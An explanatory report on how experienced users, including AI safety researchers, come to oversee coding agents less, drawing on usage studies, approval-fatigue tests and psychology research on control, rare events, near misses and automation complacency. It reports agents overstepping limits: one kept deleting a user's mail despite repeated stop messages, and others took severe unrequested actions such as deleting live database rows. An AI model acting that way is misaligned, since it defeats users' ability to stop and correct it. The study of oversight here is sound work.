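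The February study also covers Anthropic's own staff. Between August and December 2025, they went from intervening 5.4 times per session to 3.3, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. New models came out during those months, so staff may have been just as watchful in December and found less to correct. By August 2026, they also had much more to watch. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that interactive agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. People with that much to read will leave a lot unread, however dangerous they think that is.

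### Experts hand over more at a time

The number of sessions is a crude measure of experience, because someone can use an agent every day and know little about the work it does. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) therefore measures users' expertise at the task, using about 400,000 sessions from 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude read each transcript and rated the user on a five-point scale from novice to expert. It considered how precisely they gave directions, what they asked the agent to verify, and whether they corrected the agent more often than it corrected them. An accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert if they know exactly which rules a bookkeeping script must enforce, while a senior engineer asking a first question about the Rust programming language counts as a beginner.

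A typical instruction from a novice led to about five agent actions, and one from an expert led to about 12. Much of this gap comes from differences in the work. When Anthropic adjusted for the type and value of the task, the month, the user's occupation and the model, each step up the expertise scale was associated with 9% more actions, or about 41% more over the four steps from novice to expert. The rating itself may explain part of this smaller gap, because a precise instruction raises the user's score and also gives the agent more to do before it has to stop.

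Experts also got better results. Novices reached a verified success, with evidence such as passing tests, in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for people rated intermediate or higher. In sessions that ran into trouble, novices reached a verified success 4% of the time and experts 15%. So people who delegate more aren't necessarily careless. But the study didn't measure harm, and an agent can leak a credential while finishing a task.

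### Why approval becomes a reflex

The 93% acceptance rate that Anthropic reported for permission prompts dates from March 2026. By August the rate was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). If Anthropic counted the same way both times, refusals fell from 7% to 3% in under five months. Agents may have been proposing fewer bad actions. But by then about half of command-line users of Claude Code had written rules that let some commands run without a prompt. If those commands were mostly routine, the remaining prompts should have been riskier and been refused more often.

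Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that Claude asks them to approve. A plan usually comes before the work starts and describes what the agent intends to do, whereas a permission prompt interrupts the work to show a command, which may give the user little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a review of 290 reports of agents mishandling files, counts 31 in which uninformative prompts played a part. For example, someone who approves running a file called "setup.py" is approving whatever code is inside it.

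Even a clear prompt may not be worth the time it takes to read. Suppose someone gets 200 prompts a day, needs ten seconds to read each one properly, and would find one harmful request in every 1,000. They would spend about 2.8 hours reading for each harmful request they caught. If the damage would take an hour to repair, approving everything unread would save time. That saving would matter much less if the harmful request would expose a colleague's data, but the user makes the same click in either case, and nearly always nothing bad follows. Users develop approval fatigue as clicking "approve" becomes a routine step in getting the agent to continue.

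Anthropic tested how well people catch the rare dangerous request. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour Anthropic was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

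Fatigue during the session seems to explain the fall from 17% to 5%, but it can't explain why five out of six people missed the command early on. They may have brought the habit from their jobs. They also had nothing of their own at stake in the test environment, so they may have been less careful than they would be on a live project.

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners, one of whom complained that having to click something every ten seconds "defeats the point of being faster". They then surveyed others, 107 of whom answered questions about permissions. In the survey, 48% said they read requests carefully, 21% said they approved by default, and 34% said they had become less careful over time. The researchers think the last figure is probably too low because it is self-reported.

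### Two readings of rising autonomy

These records fit two explanations of how experienced users oversee agents. The users may have learned when to step in, ignoring harmless steps and focusing on the few that matter. Or they may have grown so used to the risk that, after hundreds of uneventful sessions, they would miss a dangerous action as easily as a harmless one.

Some of the survey answers favour the first account. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 77% of practitioners said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 82% were more willing to grant permission in an isolated environment. Experienced developers also seem to take more care over finished work. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026) examined 6,819 agent-written changes that software projects had accepted. Core developers reviewed the agent's work more deeply than peripheral contributors,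 who tended to accept it even when checks were incomplete. But core developers have to maintain the project afterwards, so responsibility may explain their care just as well as experience does.

Other surveys favour the second. In *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026), respondents who used agents more were on average more willing to take risks for a bigger payoff and more inclined to trust the agent over themselves. Individual answers varied widely, and some of that trust may be deserved. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), developers who considered monitoring more demanding were also more likely to agree that they had approved code they didn't fully understand, which is harder to defend.

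The rise in interruptions is Anthropic's main evidence for the first account, but people's reasons for interrupting make it weaker than it looks. When Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by cause, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Less often, people had received enough help, wanted to take the next step themselves, or had changed their minds about the task. A few interruptions may have prevented damage, but most seem to have been about getting the work done properly.

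An interruption can also come too late. Summer Yue repeatedly told her agent to stop, but it kept deleting. In a log of her session, she would look like an attentive user who intervened several times in three minutes.

Researchers outside Anthropic can now check some of this. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford study, collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. Claude Code users in this group interrupted about 4.5% of turns, and the rate stayed stable over eight months. This is compatible with Anthropic's finding that interruptions rise with experience. Anthropic tracked users by number of sessions, while *SWE-chat* tracked the whole group by date, so a steady arrival of beginners could hide a rise among people who stayed.

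The developers objected far more often after the agent had finished. They corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts. This is a reasonable way to supervise code, which they can still throw away, but it couldn't undo an email the agent had already sent.

Security flaws also remained despite frequent objections. An automated scanner found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines when agents had written nearly all the code, compared with 0.12 when people had written all of it and 0.15 when people and agents had shared the work. Developers objected about equally often in all three cases. The projects may have differed in other ways, and people who publish their logs aren't typical users. Still, these developers seem to have been much better at noticing that an agent had done the wrong task than at noticing that its code was insecure.

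### Data that would separate the readings

The two accounts predict different things about harm, which companies could check with records they already have or could easily collect:

| Evidence | If users have learned when to step in | If users have grown used to the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Serious unwanted actions per 1,000, on similar tasks | Flat or falling with experience | Rising with experience |
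| Timing of interruptions | Mostly before the damage | Mostly after it |
| Use of auto-approve | Mainly in sandboxes or on files with backups | Everywhere, including live systems |
| Dangerous requests planted as a test | Experienced users catch more | Experienced users catch fewer |

The comparison would have to follow the same people over time and include those who quit, or survivorship bias would make experience look safer than it is. It would also need many sessions, because serious harm is rare. In the February study, Claude classified only 0.8% of customers' agent actions as irreversible, and most of those were presumably what the user wanted. Anthropic has millions of sessions, and the public logs are growing. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) combined some of the Stanford collection with another source, for a total of 20,574 sessions.

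Anthropic has already done a similar analysis of its permission settings. It had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only sessions from users who had agreed to share data. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a severe action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rates across all sessions could be very different, and users may choose different settings for different work. The company could fill in the first row of the table by sorting the same flagged sessions by how experienced the user was.

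### Whose behaviour the records describe

None of these studies identifies which users are AI safety researchers, but they do show what is normal. Among people with 750 sessions, full auto-approve was already common by early 2026, and by that summer a quarter of all interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks bypassed. A safety researcher who works this way is doing what many heavy users do, so the choice reveals little about how dangerous they think it is. It would reveal more if safety researchers as a group used auto-approve much less, or much more, than other people with the same experience.

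The expertise in the June study is also the wrong kind for judging risk. An accountant can know every bookkeeping rule without knowing what an agent could do with the password to the accounts. In the interviews for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), developers tended to trust agents most in the areas they knew least about. One had released a feature in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and finding that the code "looked legit". Professional skill doesn't guarantee independent judgement even in familiar work. In a randomised trial, Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), analysts took the option their agent was assigned to favour 86% of the time. A safety researcher has thought more than most people about how agents fail, but may be new to the task and no better than others at spotting a dangerous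 command.

Most of the large datasets come from a company that sells the agent. In February, Anthropic advised against rules that would require people to approve every action, and in August it published its comparison of the auto mode classifier with human reviewers while making auto mode the default. It also reported that teams using auto mode produced about 25% more code changes. Its conclusions may be right, but it benefits from them, and outsiders can't rerun the analysis on its private logs. The company conceded in a March post that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for anyone who reviews every action carefully. The August experiment doesn't settle whether it is, because it compared the classifier with typical testers.

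Safety researchers might review an agent's actions unusually carefully, or they might click through its prompts like everyone else. Anthropic could check this among its own staff, since it knows which of them work on safety and has already studied how its employees use Claude Code.

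## Experiments on familiarity, control and trust in machines

Nobody knows how likely an agent is to cause harm, so usage records can't show whether an experienced user is right to relax. In an experiment, researchers can set the odds and compare them with what people believe or do. Psychologists have done this with people who feel in control of a risk, who face it many times without harm, who have a narrow escape, or who supervise a machine that is nearly always right. A safety researcher who runs an agent for months will probably experience all four.

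### Feeling in control

The idea that people overrate their control over chance comes from six studies by the psychologist Ellen Langer, reported in *The Illusion of Control* (1975). She defined the illusion as expecting a probability of personal success "inappropriately higher than the objective probability would warrant". She predicted that competition, choice, familiarity and involvement would cause it, because people associate these with games of skill.

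In Langer's best-known study, office workers bought $1 tickets for a lottery with a prize of $53. Half chose their own tickets, and the experimenter handed tickets to the rest. Shortly before the draw, Langer found out how much each person would want for their ticket. Those who had chosen wanted over $8 on average, and the others wanted about $2. Each ticket had a 1 in 53 chance of winning, or about 2%. Someone who valued a ticket by its expected winnings would hold out for $8 only if they thought it had about a 15% chance.

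Langer also varied how involved people were. Some ticket holders learned their three numbers over successive days, while others learned them all at once. When the experimenters offered to swap everyone's tickets for ones in a lottery with better odds, 64% of those who had learned their numbers gradually kept their tickets, compared with 32% of the others. Someone who has spent weeks writing rules for an agent and connecting it to their accounts is at least as involved as those ticket holders.

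But Langer inferred a belief about odds from a price, much as observers infer a researcher's beliefs from their use of an agent, and with the same weakness. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021), in *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control*, point out that her tickets featured football players, letters or symbols. People who chose a ticket may have liked it more because it showed their favourite player, or dreaded the regret of giving it up and seeing it win. Either would raise the price without changing what they thought of the odds. Clark and Wohl (2021), in a review of her paper's influence on gambling research, are careful to describe her finding in terms of how people act.

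Attempts to replicate the finding have often failed. Gelman (2015), in *The illusion of the illusion of control*, pointed to four replication experiments that Kühberger and colleagues published in 1995, and concluded that the illusion seems less robust than Langer had implied. Klusowski and colleagues had expected it to be robust, but in 17 experiments with 10,825 participants, they found that having a choice rarely made people feel more likely to win.

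One experiment tested whether the study's measures could detect a change in confidence. Participants received 50 cents and could bet any part of it on a number from 1 to 6. When every number had a 35% chance of winning, people who chose their number and people who received a random one both bet 18 cents on average. When the chances ranged from 10% to 60%, so choosing well helped, people who chose bet 25 cents and the others bet 20.

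Choosers gave higher probabilities in some of the experiments. With three identical boxes, one of which held a dollar, they gave their own box a 35.6% chance on average, while people with an assigned box gave theirs 32.1%. But about three-quarters of the participants thought their box was no more or less likely to win than chance. The difference seems to have come from a minority who thought from the start that one box was luckier, and who could be sure of getting it only if they chose. Similarly, a researcher who picks an agent, sets it up and then trusts it may have trusted that kind of agent before picking it.

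Driving is a better comparison than a lottery, because drivers have real control. In *The effect of perceived control on risk taking*, Horswill and McKenna (1999) showed video simulations to 96 drivers and told half to imagine that they were driving and half that they were passengers. Those who imagined driving chose significantly faster speeds, but the groups didn't differ significantly in following distance, which gaps in traffic they would accept or when they would overtake. This is only modest evidence, because if control had no effect and the four measures were independent, there would be a 19% chance of at least one passing the usual 5% test.

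*The role of control in risk perception on rural roads* (2020) reports a similar pattern from a small study on real roads. Thirteen people drove a 180 km route and rated the risk at 13 places along it. Ten others rated the same places as passengers while a research assistant drove, and a third group rated them from video. The drivers gave the lowest ratings and the video observers gave the highest. The passengers may have had good reason to trust a stranger's driving less than their own. People who know about agents only from incident reports are in much the same position as the video observers, so they may rate the risk higher than users do, even if both groups have the same facts.

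People who perceive more control also tend to show more optimistic bias, the tendency to think that bad things are less likely to happen to oneself than to other people. Klein and Helweg-Larsen (2002) found this by combining 27 samples in *Perceived Control and the Optimistic Bias*. The strength of the relationship varied with factors including nationality and whether the participants were students. In *Overview of Moderators*, Helweg-Larsen adds that control and previous experience seem mainly to affect people's estimates of their own risk, rather than of other people's.

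If the same is true of agents, a researcher could sincerely warn the public about them and still feel safe using their own. They might even be right, because someone who understands prompt injection and keeps backups faces less risk than the average user, but the bias would lead them to overestimate the difference.

None of these experiments gave people a stop button or a permission prompt. Klusowski and colleagues' results suggest that such controls would raise people's confidence only to the extent that people believed the controls worked. The main danger would then be that people are wrong about what a control does. Summer Yue's stop messages, for example, had no effect. Someone who approves permission prompts by habit may feel as safe as someone who reads them carefully, but get very little of the protection.

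An experimenter could test this by adapting the 50-cent bet. Participants would bet on whether an agent will finish a job without deleting anything important. One group would have a working stop button, another would have a button that responds too late, and a third would have no button. If people who had seen the late button fail still bet more than people with no button, the button itself would be increasing their confidence.

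### Learning from uneventful use

Doctors and parents sometimes disagree about vaccines even when they have the same statistics. A parent may read that about one child in 14,000 has a seizure after the diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis vaccine. The doctor knows this figure too, but has vaccinated many children and has probably never seen one have a seizure afterward. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) use this example in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* to introduce the idea that a rare event affects people less if they learn about it by experience than if they read about it.

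They tested the idea on 100 students at the Technion in Haifa. Half of them read descriptions of pairs of gambles and chose between them. The other half saw two buttons for each pair and could press each one as often as they liked to see what it paid. When they felt confident enough, they chose one to play for real money.

In the choice most like a decision about an agent, students could accept a certain loss of 3 points or take a 10% chance of losing 32. The gamble is slightly worse on average, with an expected loss of 3.2 points. Among students who read the description, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who learned about the options by pressing buttons.

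These students pressed the two buttons a median of only 15 times in total for each pair of gambles. Across all the pairs, 78% of students saw the rare event less often than its probability would predict. In the pair with the 32-point loss, all 12 students who saw that loss less often than expected took the gamble, compared with 6 of the 13 who saw it at least as often as expected. Recent results also seemed to matter more than older ones. The second half of a student's presses predicted 75% of final choices, and the first half predicted 59%. A researcher who had one bad accident last year may therefore give it less weight with each month that passes without another.

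Agent users have no practice period in which failures don't count, but this doesn't seem to remove the effect. In an earlier experiment by Barron and Erev, every press counted towards the result, and people still chose the gamble with the 32-point loss 60% of the time.

Safety researchers have also read a lot about how agents fail, but experience can quickly outweigh a description of a risk. When people choose repeatedly between losing 1 point for certain and a 1-in-20 chance of losing 20, they tend to start with the certain loss and switch to the gamble after fewer than five rounds of feedback. Neither choice is a mistake, because both options lose 1 point per round on average, but five rounds are far too few to learn anything useful about a 1-in-20 risk.

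Psychologists disagree about why this happens. Fox and Hadar argued in 2006 that the cause was mostly sampling error, meaning that the button-pressers had seen few rare events and chose reasonably given what they had seen. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, found that people underweight rare events by more than sampling error can explain. If researchers are relaxed about agents only because they haven't seen a failure yet, good statistics from thousands of other users should correct them, but the statistics may not be enough if people underweight rare events even after seeing a fair sample.

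Sampling error alone can mislead many people. If each use of an agent has a probability p of causing a serious failure, and the uses are independent, the chance of n uses without a serious failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. With a 1% failure rate, the chance of getting through 30 uses is 0.99³⁰, or about 74%. Among 100 researchers who had each used such an agent 30 times, about 74 would have seen no serious failure.

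The same formula gives the highest failure rate still plausible after a clean record. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for p gives the failure rate at which a clean record of that length would occur only 5% of the time. For large n, this is about 3/n, the earlier limit, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Uses without a failure | Chance of this record if the true failure rate is 1% | Highest failure rate still plausible (95% confidence) |
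|---|---|---|
| 30 | 74% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 37% | 3.0% |
| 300 | 5% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 0.3% |

A limit of 1% after 300 clean uses may be good enough for files with a backup, but not for other people's confidential mail.

A clean record should still reassure people somewhat. Suppose a researcher initially thinks an agent's failure rate is equally likely to be 1% or 0.01%. After 30 clean uses, they should put the chance of the higher rate at 43%, down from 50%. After 300, they should put it at 5%. So a researcher who relaxes after a year of daily use may be reasoning well, but a month is probably too short to justify relaxing.

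This arithmetic assumes that the next use will resemble the earlier ones, which wasn't true when Yue moved from a test inbox to her real one. A new model, a new tool or an attacker who has just found the user's address could also make a clean record a poor guide. To rely on a clean record, a researcher needs to know which conditions it covers as well as how long it is.

### Narrow escapes

A near miss is an event that could easily have ended in disaster but, by luck, didn't. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, argued that organisations learn less from near misses than from obvious failures, because managers treat near misses as successes and feel safer afterwards. In one study, students and NASA staff rated a project manager whose mission had succeeded, failed or narrowly escaped failure. They rated the manager whose mission narrowly escaped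 failure about as highly as the one whose mission succeeded.

In another experiment, Dillon and Tinsley had students operate a simulated rover and paid them according to how well they did. The students received a warning of a severe sandstorm. The storm was 95% likely and, if it hit, had a 40% chance of wrecking the rover's wheels, so driving on carried a 38% risk. Some students also learned that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed. Dillon, Tinsley and Peter Madsen reported in a 2011 *Harvard Business Review* article that three-quarters of these students drove on, compared with 13% of the others.

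Part of this difference may be reasonable. If a storm had a 40% chance of wrecking the wheels, the rover would survive three storms in a row only 22% of the time, so surviving three is some evidence that the 40% figure is too high. But Dillon and Tinsley distinguish the statistical risk people calculate from the risk they feel, and attribute the riskier choices to a lower feeling of risk.

This distinction offers another explanation for why some researchers' actions don't seem to match their warnings. Researchers may report the risk they have calculated when they write a paper or answer a survey, but go by the risk they feel when they decide whether to leave an agent running over lunch. A few lucky escapes could lower the felt risk without changing the calculated one, and a researcher could then grow bolder while still believing everything in the paper.

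Professional experience doesn't necessarily prevent this. Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security* reports on research by Dillon, Tinsley and Matthew Cronin that covered both professional risk experts and the general public. In both groups, people who had experienced a near miss with flooding or a possible hurricane took fewer precautions against later disasters. AIHA's *Interpreting near misses* gives a more optimistic view of safety professionals, describing them as almost the only people who routinely treat near misses as warnings before anything bad has happened. Both can be true if professionals treat near misses as warnings when they investigate other people's accidents but forget to do so with their own.

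Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* that people take more risk if they see a near miss as a disaster that didn't happen, and take more precautions if they see it as a disaster that almost happened. Suppose an agent tries to delete a live database and fails only because its password has expired. One user may conclude that the setup is safe, and another that only the expired password saved the data.

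The two users would also update their beliefs in opposite directions. Suppose each starts out thinking that the agent is equally likely to have a 1% or a 0.1% chance of attempting such a deletion in any session, and this is the only attempt in their first 100 sessions. A user who counts it as an attempt should raise the probability of the 1% rate from 50% to 80%. A user who records 100 sessions without trouble, because no data was lost, will lower it to 29%.

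People are more likely to interpret a near miss cautiously when it causes visible damage. Dillon and Tinsley (2015), in *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*, asked people how they would respond to an approaching hurricane. Those who had heard about an earlier near miss without damage were less likely to say they would protect themselves than those who had heard nothing or had heard about a near miss with visible damage. General willingness to take risks was the same in every group, but hearing about the harmless near miss made people more optimistic. The hurricane was imaginary, and people might be more careful when facing a real one.

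Yue could see her mail disappearing, so these results suggest that the accident would make her more careful. But when an agent reads a planted instruction and happens to ignore it, the user usually notices nothing. Users are therefore most likely to mistake the near misses that would teach them most about prompt injection for normal use. Sociologists use the term "normalisation of deviance" for the process by which a whole organisation gets used to such near misses.

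### Supervising a machine that is usually right

Pilots, air traffic controllers and plant operators supervised automated systems for decades before anyone supervised a coding agent. Researchers who study them call it complacency when people watch an automated system too little and miss its failures, and automation bias when people follow a system's advice without checking it properly.

A 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh shows how complacency develops. Volunteers in a flight simulator steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automated system watched the engines for faults. The system's reliability stayed constant for some volunteers and varied for others. After about 20 minutes, those with the constant system were much worse than the others at noticing faults it missed. When volunteers only had to watch the engines, they noticed these faults efficiently whether or not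 the reliability varied.

Parasuraman and Manzey, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), reviewed this experiment and many later ones. They concluded that complacency occurs when people do several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. They found that it affects experts as well as novices and that practice alone doesn't remove it. Automation bias also affects both groups, and neither training nor instructions reliably prevent it.

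Most people who use agents work under these conditions, because an agent is meant to free its user for other work. A safety researcher who starts a coding agent and goes back to writing a paper is like someone steering by hand while an automated system monitors the engines. Knowing about complacency may not help much, since the experts in these studies knew their systems well and still became complacent. Watching the agent the whole time would help, but it would leave the researcher little reason to use one.

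Some engineers object to the word complacency. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that people are complacent only if they check a system less often than is optimal, and that even an optimal checker will miss some failures. This is a good objection when checking would take longer than repairing the damage, but not when a missed failure could expose other people's private data.

According to a NASA presentation on responses to automation failure, more automation brings larger benefits when the system works and larger problems when it fails, partly because people lose track of what is going on. The presentation recommends transparency, meaning that the system should show people enough of what it is doing for them to keep up. An agent that does this can easily produce more text than anyone has time to read.

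Experiments on AI agents have found similar problems. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), Gaole He, Gianluca Demartini and Ujwal Gadiraju had 248 people work with agents on six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or making a credit card payment, in a simulated environment. The agent wrote a step-by-step plan and then carried it out, and the experimenters varied how much people took part in each stage. The agents worked well when the plan was good and people stepped in where necessary during execution. But people easily misplaced their trust when a plan merely looked plausible. Claude Code users reject plans far more often than they refuse permission prompts, but that doesn't show they reject the right ones.

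Anthropic's test with planted dangerous commands is closer to the cockpit experiments. Testers caught a smaller share of the commands as a session went on, which looks very much like complacency. The test may understate the problem for someone who runs several agents at once, if the testers had only one session to watch. A more realistic test would plant harmless imitations of dangerous commands in people's ordinary work, with their consent, and compare safety researchers with other engineers who use agents equally often.

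### Students, pilots and safety researchers

These findings may not apply to people who study AI failures for a living. Hertwig's students played for 2 cents a point, and many of Klusowski's participants were online workers who could win a dollar or less. The participants also couldn't change the odds of a gamble, whereas a safety researcher can do so by adding a sandbox, removing a credential or making a backup. Safety researchers can also read about other people's accidents.

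The evidence that these results apply to experts is strongest for near misses and complacency, because experimenters have found both in professionals. It is weaker for rare events, since the best-known experiment used only students, although the underlying arithmetic applies to everyone. It is weakest for the illusion of control, because choice alone has little effect in large experiments, and Klein and Helweg-Larsen found that the link between control and optimism differs between students and other people.

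Familiarity may also make people's estimates more accurate. Hertwig and colleagues cite earlier research in which doctors properly used base rates (how common each disease is) when they had learned them from their own patients, but not when they had read them as numbers. Experienced Turkish helicopter pilots judged the frequency of incidents better than trainees did. People who only read about rare events tend to give them too much weight, so someone who has never used an agent and has just read about Yue's inbox may overestimate the danger by more than a daily user underestimates it. On this view, researchers who relax after using agents are correcting a fear they got from reading about accidents.

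That is plausible for failures that users can see, but experience corrects a belief only when people find out that they were wrong. In a 2025 trial by the research group METR, 16 experienced open-source developers did 246 tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI tools. The developers expected the tools to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they thought the tools had cut it by 20%, but the tasks on which they could use AI took 19% longer. The tools have improved enormously since then, so the trial is weak evidence of how much time agents save today. Still, these developers misjudged an effect that they experienced every day and could have timed, and a leaked credential is much harder to notice.

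A researcher who has used an agent on 300 days without trouble therefore has good evidence about failures that are common and easy to see, but poor evidence about others. If an easily seen failure happened on one day in 50, the researcher would almost certainly have met it by now. If it happened on one day in 5,000, there would be a 94% chance that they had never seen it, and they would probably feel as calm as if it couldn't happen.

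## Comparison with other professions: doctors, climate scientists, engineers and others

Doctors, climate scientists and computer security specialists also warn the public about risks that many of them take. Researchers have measured both advice and conduct in these fields, sometimes in samples thousands of times larger than the handful of safety researchers in Field's survey. Their results suggest four causes of a gap between advice and conduct. An expert may have information the audience lacks, and so know when a rule doesn't apply. An expert may have different values, and so weigh the same outcomes differently. Structural pressure, such as a deadline or the customs of a field, may make it much easier to go against the advice. Or the expert may misjudge the risk. Only the last cause involves a mistake about the danger, and in all four cases the expert can still give the advice sincerely.

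### The same odds, a different choice

Values can lead to different choices even when everyone has the same information. In *Physicians recommend different treatments for patients than they would choose for themselves*, Ubel, Angott and Zikmund-Fisher (2011) gave American primary care doctors a hypothetical choice between two treatments. They randomly assigned the doctors to say either which treatment they would choose if they were the patient or which they would recommend to a patient.

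One scenario involved a new strain of bird flu, and Gupta (2011), in *What Would You Do, Doc?*, gives the odds that the doctors read:

| Outcome | Without treatment | With treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 10% | about 6% |
| Hospital stay, a week on average | 30% | 15% |
| Permanent paralysis from the treatment | 0% | 4% |

The 6% combines the 5% who would die of flu despite the treatment and the 1% whom the treatment would kill. Refusing treatment therefore adds four percentage points to the risk of death and removes four points from the risk of paralysis. Someone who weighs outcomes by their probability should refuse only if they think paralysis is worse than death. Among the 698 doctors who replied, 62.9% of those who imagined being the patient refused the treatment, but only 48.5% of those who were advising a patient recommended refusing it.

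A second scenario offered two operations for colon cancer, each of which cured 80% of patients. One killed more people, while the other left a few with complications such as a colostomy or chronic diarrhoea. Among 242 doctors, 37.8% chose the deadlier operation for themselves and 24.5% recommended it.

Each doctor answered only one version, so the experiment can't show which doctors would contradict themselves. But if the two groups were alike, at least 14% of doctors would have answered the two bird flu questions differently. Both questions gave the same figures, so a difference in perceived risk is an unlikely explanation.

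Ubel thinks the cause is emotion. In Medical Xpress' *Doctors recommend different treatments for patients than for themselves* (2011), he says that people in his team's research preferred paralysis or a colostomy to death, but that fear of these side effects can push them away from the "right" decision. A doctor advising somebody else feels less of that fear. Gupta suggests that doctors may be more candid when choosing for themselves, because they don't have to defend the choice to anyone. *Physicians’ views and knowledge on the antibiotic treatment of pneumonia* similarly suggests that doctors choose palliative care for themselves more often than for their patients because they are free from the expectations of families, employers and society when the decision is their own.

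If Ubel is right, patients should trust what doctors recommend over what they do, and if Gupta is right, the doctors' own choices may be more honest. The experiment doesn't settle who is right. Either way, doctors' choices don't show that they privately think the danger is smaller than they tell patients.

A safety researcher could likewise advise the public to keep agents away from email but connect one to their own, while estimating the same chance of a leak in both cases. They might mind a leak less than other people do, or dislike sorting mail more. The comparison fails when the mailbox also contains other people's secrets, because the doctors were imagining risks to their own bodies. A researcher's willingness to risk their own embarrassment doesn't justify risking the exposure of a colleague's medical details.

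### Knowing when a rule doesn't apply

Experts may also break rules because they know which ones matter. Finkelstein, Persson and colleagues (2022) tested this in *A Taste of Their Own Medicine*, using Swedish records of nearly 5.9 million people to measure how often patients followed 63 guidelines on prescription drugs, such as taking statins after a heart attack. About 149,000 of the patients were doctors or had a doctor as a partner, parent or child.

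People without a doctor in the close family followed the guidelines 54.4% of the time, while similar people with one followed them 50.6% of the time. Doctors were 8.4 points less likely to follow them. The gap between families is modest, since the average person encounters about 36 of these guidelines in a lifetime and would follow one or two fewer with a doctor in the family. But according to many explanations, patients ignore guidelines because of ignorance or poor communication, which would lead us to expect people with a doctor in the family to follow them more often.

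Finkelstein and colleagues considered several other causes of the gap. Doctors' families are richer than average, and richer people generally follow guidelines more often, so income should have narrowed the gap. Doctors may also be more comfortable with taking drugs, or find it easier to get them. But their families did worse both on rules against taking a drug and on rules in favour of taking one, by 3.4 and 2.9 points. If comfort or access were the whole explanation, they would have done well on the rules in favour.

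Private information should matter most where the official evidence is weak. For drugs that pregnant women should take only when clearly necessary, the gap was 2.3 points, and for drugs they shouldn't take at all it was 1.2. For guidelines on elderly people and specific diagnoses, the gap was 3.7 points where the evidence was weaker and 3.4 where it was stronger, a difference too small to distinguish. So private information probably explains part of the gap, but expert families also depart from guidelines with strong support. Finkelstein and colleagues note that some of these families may be overconfident, since other studies have found that patients do worse when practitioners depart from prescribing guidelines.

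The largest gap, 5.2 points, was for antibiotics. These guidelines tell doctors to start with a drug that targets a narrow range of bacteria, which slows the spread of resistance but may not be best for the individual patient. Doctors and their families were therefore least likely to follow the guidelines where a rule mainly protected other people. This is a reason to doubt that understanding the risk will make safety researchers especially careful with shared mailboxes, because people who understand why a rule exists can also see when somebody else gets most of the benefit.

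The result may not hold everywhere. Finkelstein and colleagues cite a study of the American military in which doctors were slightly more likely than other personnel to avoid low-value care and to get high-value care. Swedish doctors' families may also have had good medical reasons that don't appear in prescription records.

Security specialists are a closer comparison for researchers who use agents, because their advice also concerns planted links and malicious files. Ion, Reeder and Consolvo (2015), in *no one can hack my mind*, surveyed 231 people with at least five years' experience in computer security and 294 members of the public. The specialists mostly followed their own advice. For example, 73% used a password manager for at least some accounts, compared with 24% of the public, and 89% used two-factor authentication, compared with 62%. But 38% of the specialists said they often clicked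 on links from people they didn't know, compared with 12% of the public.

One specialist recommended never opening email from strangers, then admitted to doing it all the time and added, "I tell my mother not to." Others said they could tell when breaking a rule was safe but less technical people couldn't. Another had never found a more precise way to explain to them what was safe. Public advice has to be short and work for people who can't judge the exceptions, so experts can sincerely recommend rules stricter than they themselves need.

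Specialists were still breaking some of their own rules ten years later. In *Replication*, Ortloff, Tang and colleagues (2025) surveyed 75 specialists, and 80% thought it was good advice to tell non-technical users not to open attachments from unknown senders. Only 11% followed this advice themselves, compared with 56% of the public. Another 6% gave an answer that didn't fit the choices, so at least 63% must have recommended a rule that they broke at least occasionally. The two groups were closer on links from unknown senders, which 65% of the specialists and 82% of the public said they avoided clicking. The specialists gave automatic software updates their highest average rating, but only 32% had their own operating systems update automatically, slightly fewer than the public. Some preferred to wait to see whether an update was stable.

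Ortloff and colleagues attribute such differences to specialists' confidence or knowledge. Confidence without knowledge would produce much the same survey answers, and these surveys didn't check whether the specialists' exceptions were safe. Ion and colleagues mention a study of a large company in which employees with technical job titles encountered more malware than those with less technical ones. The technical staff may have spent more time on their computers, but if so, their knowledge didn't protect them enough to offset the extra exposure. The 2025 sample was also small, and nearly two-thirds of it came from the researchers' personal contacts.

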